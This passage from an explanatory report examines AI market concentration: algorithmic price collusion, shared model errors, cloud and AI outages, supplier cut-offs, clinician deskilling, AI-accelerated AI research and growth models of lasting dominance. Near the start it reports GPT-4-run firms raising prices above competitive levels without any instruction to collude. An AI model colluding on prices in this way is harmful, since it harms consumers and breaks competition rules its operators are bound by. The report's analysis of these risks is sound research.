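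Q-learning programs need a very large number of practice rounds, more than a real shop could realistically run. Language models don't need them, because their training already covers a good deal about pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had competing firms in a simulated market set prices with GPT-4. Prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small, apparently harmless changes in the instructions affected how high they went. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several products between them, each specialising in some, even though they could not communicate directly.

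The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase took about a year to appear.

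Software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. It doesn't show how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or competing stations may have bought software from the same vendor. The study also covers a product that is almost identical everywhere and whose prices rivals can see at once. Many other products have neither feature, and the study of AI pricing at US companies found clearly higher markups only among medium-sized companies.

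Algorithmic collusion can occur only when there are few sellers in the market where the software sets prices, but there can be many sellers of AI. Two petrol stations could keep prices high using programs from different developers, even if a hundred other developers offered similar programs.

### Would more AI suppliers reduce the similarity?

If a lack of competing developers were the main cause of shared errors, two models from the same developer would share far more errors than two from different developers. The difference is fairly small in the studies that measured it.

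| Test | Different developers | Same developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models: same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 62% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models: same wrong answer when both are wrong | 40% | 46% |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed questions: correlation of errors | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Chen, 15 models, harder questions: correlation of errors | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The figures from Kim and colleagues control for other features, including the models' accuracy, which had a much stronger effect. In the test with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates and did not detect additional similarity within model families.

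Shared data and methods are a more likely cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web text, similar model designs, training to predict the next word, and similar methods of refining models afterwards. Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites work that attributes the similarity to training on human feedback. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that they could get similar answers from models without this refinement just by changing the prompt. They argue that models probably acquire the tendency in their initial training and that later training only reveals or strengthens it.

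If they are right, a market split equally among a hundred developers, with an HHI of only 100, could still offer models that share many blind spots. Breaking up a dominant developer would do little to reduce this overlap if its successors kept training on the same data in the same way.

Concentration could still contribute indirectly. Developers that train their models on a leader's answers may copy its mistakes along with its abilities, so the cheap models that limit the leader's prices may be poor substitutes when its model fails. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation also showed that having more suppliers helps when the alternative is everyone using one identical model.

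A different kind of system may provide a better check on a language model than another language model would. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) tested several models on sorting political texts into categories. Current language models misclassified many of the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, shared fewer of their errors. A bank that uses a chatbot for loan decisions might therefore get a more independent check from an older statistical model or an experienced loan officer than from a second chatbot.

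## Outages, cut-offs and lost skills: evidence on fragility

Fragility can come from models that share mistakes, or from a service that stops working for all its users at once. The most detailed records of such outages come from security software and cloud computing, where a few companies already serve much of the economy and have published accounts of what went wrong.

### The CrowdStrike update

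CrowdStrike sells software that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. It frequently sends small updates to those computers to keep up with new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, and only Windows computers that were online during that time could have received it.

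CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mismatch between two parts of the software. One expected 21 pieces of information about each event, but the other supplied only 20. Earlier updates and tests had accepted any value for the 21st piece, so nobody noticed that it was missing. The July update was the first to check that piece, which made the software try to read a value that did not exist. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error brought down the whole computer.

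Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was still widespread because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the update did not repair the crashed machines, so Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for fixing computers by hand. About 99 percent of Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

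CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the kind of update that caused the outage to all customers at once. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these updates in stages too, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. A dominant supplier can therefore greatly reduce the damage its failures cause without losing any customers.

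### The Amazon cloud outage

The failure at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began late on October 19, 2025, in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the directory that other computers use to find a database called DynamoDB. AWS runs three independent copies of the program that updates this directory, so that the others can keep working if one fails. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the directory with no address for the database.

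Engineers restored the addresses by hand in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers lost track of many of them while the database was unreachable. It then tried to re-register so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart parts of the system. Next, delays in connecting new servers to the network made some healthy equipment look faulty, so automatic checks took it out of service.

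The messaging app Signal was down for hours during an AWS outage, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS did not publish how many customers lost service, so the scale of the outage is harder to judge than that of the CrowdStrike outage.

Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use them, although the copies fell behind. Some customers depended on Virginia without having chosen it. For about an hour and a half, users of AWS's data-analysis service Redshift worldwide could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift checked those logins in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account check locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

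The three copies of the directory program gave AWS less protection than it expected, because they shared a design and the fault was in how they interacted. AWS turned the program off worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### When AI services go down

The best-documented outage at a major AI developer also began with a routine update, which OpenAI's servers installed automatically on the night of June 9, 2025. The update restarted a program that manages network connections, causing a conflict with another program, and many servers dropped off the network. At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. The company has since stopped automatic daily updates on those machines. Most requests still succeeded throughout, and a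 customer with a second supplier could have sent the failed ones there.

That would have been harder on September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common at each service but rarely happen at all three at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the first errors at about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok and about 14:43 for ChatGPT. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm them.

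OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, later confirmed an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic has contracts to rent compute from SpaceX, so it may have been one of those partners. If it was, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude was relying on the same building for both. But Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, concluded that the evidence pointed to overlapping outages rather than a single one.

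Published reliability figures give an idea of how unusual the overlap was. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days, ChatGPT was available 99.64 percent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 percent. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for

0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours = 0.047 hours

or about 3 minutes every 90 days and 11 minutes a year. On September 3, they overlapped for at least 34 minutes, which is about three years' worth. One morning cannot establish that the outages are linked, though. Independent outages would also overlap now and then, and they would do so for half an hour every few years rather than for a few minutes every quarter.

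Serious disruptions seem to be getting more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of problems that US users reported with four AI apps. The analysis found 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, counting days when an app received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. If that median covers the whole period, growth in users may explain part of the increase, because a similar fault would produce more reports in 2026 than in 2025.

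### When a supplier refuses service

A supplier can also cut off a customer on purpose, as Anthropic did when it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025. A supplier loses money during an outage and works to restore the service, but a customer that has been cut off deliberately has to find a replacement or wait for the supplier to change its mind.

Windsurf had a few days' notice, which is more than an outage gives. That may be enough time to send requests to a different model, but probably not to check that a coding tool works as well with it. The cut-off threatened Windsurf more than its users, because a programmer who wanted Claude could switch to another tool that still offered it, including Anthropic's own.

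Having several suppliers should help more against refusals than against outages. A refusal usually targets one customer, and the supplier's rivals have a strong commercial incentive to serve that customer. If one developer dominated the market, a customer it refused might have no comparable alternative.

Competition gives less protection when a government, rather than a developer, cuts off access. A company can store an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot switch it off. But if Congress adopted the House chairs' proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, a contractor would have to stop using its copy on those contracts, even though the model still worked, and could not replace it with one from another Chinese developer.

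### What financial authorities can and cannot see

Banks and insurers are a good place to look for dependence on common suppliers because regulators already collect information on the outside companies they use. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reviewed what those authorities know about AI. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that growing use of generative AI could make financial firms critically dependent on a few suppliers. Building a model comparable to the suppliers' would be too expensive for most of these firms, so they can either rent one or not use generative AI.

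Some of the best figures come from surveys by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

| UK financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI uses that outside companies implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of all providers named | 18% | 44% |

The increase is large, but firms rated only about 16 percent of the uses that outside companies had implemented as highly material, which is about 5 percent of all their AI uses (0.33 × 0.16). An outage in 2024 would therefore have inconvenienced most firms rather than caused a crisis. The danger would grow if firms moved AI into payments or lending decisions while continuing to choose the same suppliers.

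The Financial Stability Board considers how vital a service is, how few companies provide it, how easily users could replace it, and how many important institutions would suffer if it failed. Authorities know least about how easily users could replace a service. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and an international organisation. It found little sign that they were examining ease of replacement in any depth. Few assessed how vital AI services are, and those that did tended to rely on the firms' own judgement. Authorities also define AI differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, and their surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers.

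Firms may not know which models and clouds they depend on. A bank might buy fraud detection from one company and customer service software from another without realising that both rent the same model, or that both models run in the same cloud. The board suggests collecting estimates of the cost and time needed to switch between AI services. Those figures would probably be a better guide to fragility than another count of suppliers. Few authorities collect data on whether firms' AI systems might all react to the market in the same way, so the warning that they could do so in a crisis remains largely untested.

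### Do people lose the skills to work without AI?

When an AI system fails, the last alternative is often a person who can do the job without it. Evidence that such skills can weaken comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

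Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system but still did some examinations without it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that in 1,443 of these examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. This means the doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The estimate is quite uncertain, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

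The doctors may have become less attentive because they had got used to the AI's help. But the researchers did not assign examinations to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after it was introduced. If the centres began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have fallen even if the doctors' skills had not changed. Seasonal or other trends could also have contributed. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they measured. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

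A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

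| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gave up AI for good, but less so for one whose system suddenly failed, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

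The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a loss among experienced doctors. Its margin of error runs roughly from a fall to 23 percent to a rise to 31 percent. AI had made no clear difference to these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and some might learn from it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed later examinations better, but the study included only six doctors.

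All these doctors had learned to examine patients before AI arrived or had used it for a limited time. Nobody can yet study the harder case of a hospital whose staff have worked with AI for their whole careers. A loss of skill would also have little to do with market concentration, since doctors could get out of practice just as quickly if ten companies sold the software.

### Are large suppliers safer?

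Relying on a few large suppliers has advantages. Large suppliers can afford security teams and spare equipment that a small company cannot, and the Financial Stability Board lists better resilience and protection from cyberattacks among the benefits of using well-resourced providers. It also warns that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems too complicated to manage. A large supplier can sometimes repair a failure for all its customers at once, as AWS engineers did when they restored the database's addresses. This was harder in the CrowdStrike failure because the damage was on customers' own machines.

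A second supplier also costs money. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year to keep a backup for ChatGPT tested and ready. At the uptime OpenAI reported, ChatGPT is unavailable for about 32 hours a year. A backup that almost never failed at the same time would cover nearly all of those hours, for about $3,200 each. That might be worth paying for an airline's customer service, but not for a firm that uses AI to edit its newsletters.

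If the backup is also down for a tenth of the hours when ChatGPT is down, the company still gets 28 hours of cover at about $3,500 an hour, so its decision hardly changes. But in the remaining 3 hours, the company has no working service, and neither do others with the same two suppliers. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several services fail together.

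These rare hours can do more harm than all the others combined. Imagine 100 hospitals that each use a different small AI supplier, and each supplier is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the rest. If the hospitals all moved to one large supplier that was down only 0.5 percent of the time, each would have half as much downtime. But neighbouring hospitals can take patients from one hospital in difficulty, not from 100. Suppose, as an illustration, that the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected at the same moment. The average harm is then

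- with 100 small suppliers: 1² + 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.99
- with one large supplier: 0.005 × 100² = 50

The large supplier is twice as reliable, yet it causes about 25 times as much harm on average. To cause as little harm as the small suppliers, it would have to be down for less than two hours a year. If harm rose in proportion to the number of hospitals affected, the large supplier would be the better choice. That assumption is probably more accurate for drafting letters than for emergency care.

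A hospital choosing a supplier has little reason to consider this difference, because its own downtime halves and much of the extra harm falls on other hospitals' patients. If every hospital reasons the same way, they can all end up with the large supplier.

The hospitals could avoid most of the harm with far fewer than 100 suppliers. If they were split evenly between two suppliers, each down 0.5 percent of the time, the average harm would fall to about 25, and with ten it would fall to about 5. The HHI would fall at almost the same rate, from 10,000 to 5,000 and then 1,000. But harm falls this much only if the suppliers fail independently. If all ten ran their models in one data centre, and every outage started there, the average harm would be 50 again, while the HHI would still be 1,000.

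## Forecasts and scenarios of lasting economic dominance

Nobody has yet seen an AI company's lead become permanent. The argument that a lead could become permanent rests on forecasts, growth models, and some early measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the next model is better at research, it speeds up work on the one after that. This loop could strengthen a leader even if training costs and user data did not, because the company with the best model would also have the best research tool. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own successors without human help.

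Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but adds that full self-improvement has not arrived and is "not inevitable". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was slightly lower.

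By August, Claude was "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The Chinese news report *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (界面, 2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

None of these figures measures how quickly the models themselves improve. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively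 credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from catching up with rivals. The tasks also had clear answers, and AI has improved most on tasks of that kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

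Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

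The speed-up will not necessarily compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no strong diminishing returns, and says a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away. But that extrapolation is based on about a year of faster progress at one company.

### What would make a lead grow

Suppose AI does all the research, and a model that is twice as good does twice as much work per month. The first doubling in quality takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

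Now add a follower on the same path, always six months behind.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Leader's advantage after its first doubling | After its third | After its seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 3 times | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.02-fold |

In the first row, the follower never falls further behind in time, but its model gets steadily worse compared with the leader's. This is a reason for caution about the lags that Epoch AI and others measure in months. If progress has doubled in speed, a follower four months behind now is missing as much progress as one eight months behind was before.

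Compute may limit the loop. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up research work but does not directly give a developer more chips, and all of the developer's experiments have to share the chips it has. If progress rose with the square root of research work, doubling progress would take four times as much work. A rival with weaker models but far more chips might then keep up. The loop could also increase the power of the cloud companies that rent chips to developers.

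Leaks also help followers. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could use what it has learned, and that it can keep at least some of that knowledge secret.

A leader's internal models matter only to the extent that they are better than the models rivals can use. If Anthropic releases a model two months after it starts using it internally, OpenAI's researchers can use it only two months later than Anthropic's, provided Anthropic will sell them access. Keeping the model private for a year would give Anthropic a much larger advantage, but it would lose sales. Outsiders cannot tell how large the gap between internal and released models is now, because METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

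Using its own models to speed up AI development has not so far put Anthropic ahead of all its competitors, since OpenAI's newest model is about as good as Anthropic's. OpenAI may be getting a similar speed-up from its own models, or it may have enough compute to make up the difference.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson extends the idea of a self-reinforcing lead to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can do, with robots doing the physical work. Such an economy could turn its output into more workers by building chips and robots, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger.

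Ordinary exponential growth does not work this way. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output forever. In Davidson's example of faster growth, an economy's output Y follows

dY/dt = kY²

where k is a constant. An economy that is twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. Starting from Y₀, its output at time t is

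Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 1.5 and everyone else together starts with 1.

| kt | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's share under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 60 | 2.9 | 95% | 60% |

Just after the last row, at kt = 0.667, the equation gives the leader infinite output. No real economy could reach that, since it would run out of energy or materials first. The example therefore describes a period of accelerating growth, and the leader's final share depends on how long that period lasts.

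The result also holds if growth accelerates less sharply. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter writes the growth rate as sYᴮ, where s is a constant. Growth is exponential when B = 0 and accelerates for any B above zero. Davidson's example uses B = 1. With B = 0.5 and s = 1, the leader's share in the example would reach 71 percent at t = 1. The commenter says the essay tests whether B was 1 in the past and concludes that it was not, which leaves lower values open. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to make growth much faster.

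### Trade, copying and deterrence

The equation assumes that each side grows only from its own output, so it leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with one another, they would be the larger economy. In the same equation, with starting outputs of 1 for the United States and 3 for the rest, the US share would fall from 25 percent to about 5 percent at kt = 0.3. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share, and points out that the United States and its allies already have more than half.

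Trade can also make each side's output a source of growth for the other. If half of each side's output contributed as much to the other's growth as to its own, the lead in the example would still widen, but much more slowly. Total output would have to grow about 26-fold before the leader reached a 75 percent share, compared with about threefold without this sharing. If all output contributed equally to both sides' growth, the leader's share would stay at 60 percent.

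Even a country with more than half of world output would find it expensive to stop trading with the rest of the world. No country can make advanced chips alone, and it could take years to replace the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss, or threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms. In his example, a break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged.

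The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others can copy the leader. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can study its products, read its announcements or train their models on its models' answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then build the new machines in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large, coordinated effort by the US government, at the expense of its own companies.

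A country is more likely to outgrow the rest if one company dominates its AI market, or if its government makes its AI companies act together. If several American AI developers offered to run a German factory, its owners could bargain and keep much of the gain. A single developer could charge monopoly prices and take most of it.

Copying might still be too slow. If AI made the leader's technology advance at 100 times the old pace, a rival that took four months to copy a machine would be behind by about 33 years of progress at the old pace. But the rival could also use AI for copying, so the outcome would depend on how good its AI is and whether the leader would sell it a better one.

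Rivals' military power could also limit an economic leader. The US economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons keep the United States from simply imposing its will. An economic leader could eventually build weapons that overcome this deterrent, though that further step is more speculative. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument.

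He also suggests how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the energy and materials in space while it was ahead could keep its advantage after others had caught up in technology. This works only if the leader reaches these resources well before anyone else and the others let it keep them.

### Could a single company do it?

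In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the world and judges this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get a short lead by automating its research, then extend that lead by buying most of the available compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would also have to fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services.

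That would give the company most of the world's best cognitive work, but it would still need factories, machines and power plants. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Instead, he imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of equipment, uses it to build more equipment, and doubles the total every month. After nine months it would have

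$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else combined, if their capital had not grown.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He later revised the appendix, arguing that the race should start after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when its designs for machines would be much better. That makes a short doubling time more plausible, but it assumes that the feedback loop in research has already improved AI a great deal.

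Refusing sales that would help rivals is easier for a company than for a country, because a company's managers can decide this themselves, while a government has to stop many separate companies from selling. But a company cannot control the territory where its factories stand, and a government that saw a private firm double its industrial capacity every month would have strong security reasons to step in. Suppliers such as ASML could also demand a large share of the gains, or wait and sell to the next company to catch up.

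### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma, formalizes this debate in a model of two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. In the model, the gaps between the blocs in technology, AI use and hardware determine how much richer the leader becomes. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so zero means they are equal.

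Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended. If x is the gap in technology and z is the gap in the use of AI, the model becomes

dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

Here a is the effect of a technology lead on its own growth. It is negative if followers catch up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying. The gap in use has its own tendency to close, d, which is always negative. Wider use also improves technology, for example by generating data (b), and better technology encourages wider use (c). The lead eventually fades only if both of these hold:

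a + d < 0 and ad > bc

If a and d are both −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. When b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01, which is less than ad (0.04), so the lead fades. When b and c are both 0.3, bc is 0.09 and the lead widens, even though followers copy just as fast. A lead can therefore last without AI improving itself.

A shortage of chips may delay this second outcome, but Sytsma shows it can also protect the leader. A richer bloc can spend its extra income on chips, use more AI and become richer still. His range for this effect corresponds to annual AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. If technology and hardware gaps both fade at a rate of 0.2 and learning from use is very strong, at 0.9, the lead starts to widen once spending reaches about 3.6 percent of GDP. Cloud infrastructure spending in 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world GDP.

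Sytsma then ran the full model thousands of times with different values for these effects. Some of the results after 20 years are as follows.

| Head start | How quickly investment responds | Lead fades | Lead widens, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income is at least 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
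| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead faded, but it made an enormous gap more likely. About 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps occurred in runs where AI progress reinforced itself. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. He drew a from between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal likelihood, and that range alone made AI progress reinforce itself in about five of every eight runs. With a range from −0.30 to 0.10, it would have done so in only one run in four. He also let b and c vary from 0 to 1 because no data exist to narrow the range. The conditions for a lasting lead are therefore more informative than the share of runs that met them.

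Sytsma's upper limit for *a*, about 0.5, comes from a rough calculation. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after others have copied what they can. With METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, *a* falls to about 0.18, which is still positive. However, the calculation also assumes that only the leader has the speed-up, and the near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the leader is not the only one.

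Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. A strong package of measures to restrict the leader's chips and slow its expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it. Acting earlier generally helped.

The model leaves out a good deal that might hold a leader back. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that the strength of each effect never changes, and that countries do not form new alliances in response. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the lead would level off at a large but finite size. The model also describes blocs of countries, and a company might lose its lead faster because its researchers can leave for a nearby competitor.

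### How quickly the economy can change

All these growth arguments require a leader to turn better AI into more output quickly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation.

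If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations will be slow to adopt AI, a developer that is a year ahead may gain only a little before others catch up. For example, if hospitals need five years to reorganise around a new kind of AI, a rival whose model arrives a year late can still compete for most of them. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for one company to keep the benefits to itself.

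Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. A developer can change its own working methods without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers, so the research loop may run quickly even while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Both views can therefore be partly right, with one company far ahead in its laboratory but unable to turn that lead into control of other industries for years. Much would then depend on whether the lead lasted that long. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions so that useful technology can spread faster, which might shorten the delay that protects competitors.

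### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, published in December, Gahntz (2026) considers less extreme outcomes. He builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| | Models are cheap to build | Models are expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies sell similar models, and applications earn most of the money | "Brent Crude AI": a few large companies sell nearly identical models, and infrastructure earns most of the money |
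| **Models are not interchangeable** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields, thanks to private data and knowledge of an industry | "Big AI": each generation costs more, and a few companies stay ahead |

Gahntz argues that only the "Big AI" scenario would justify the very high valuations of today's leading developers. Investors who pay those prices are in effect betting on an oligopoly, though they could be wrong. All four scenarios carry some risk of concentration, and suppliers of chips and compute do well in every one.

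The present market resembles "Brent Crude AI" for customers who need the best model and "Generic AI" for those who can wait a few months. The research loop would push the market towards "Big AI" if it gave one developer abilities that others could not match. If useful improvements depended mainly on data from particular industries, "Specialized Frontiers" would be more likely. Gahntz presents the scenarios as possibilities to plan for, without predicting which one will happen.

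### From economic dominance to political entrenchment

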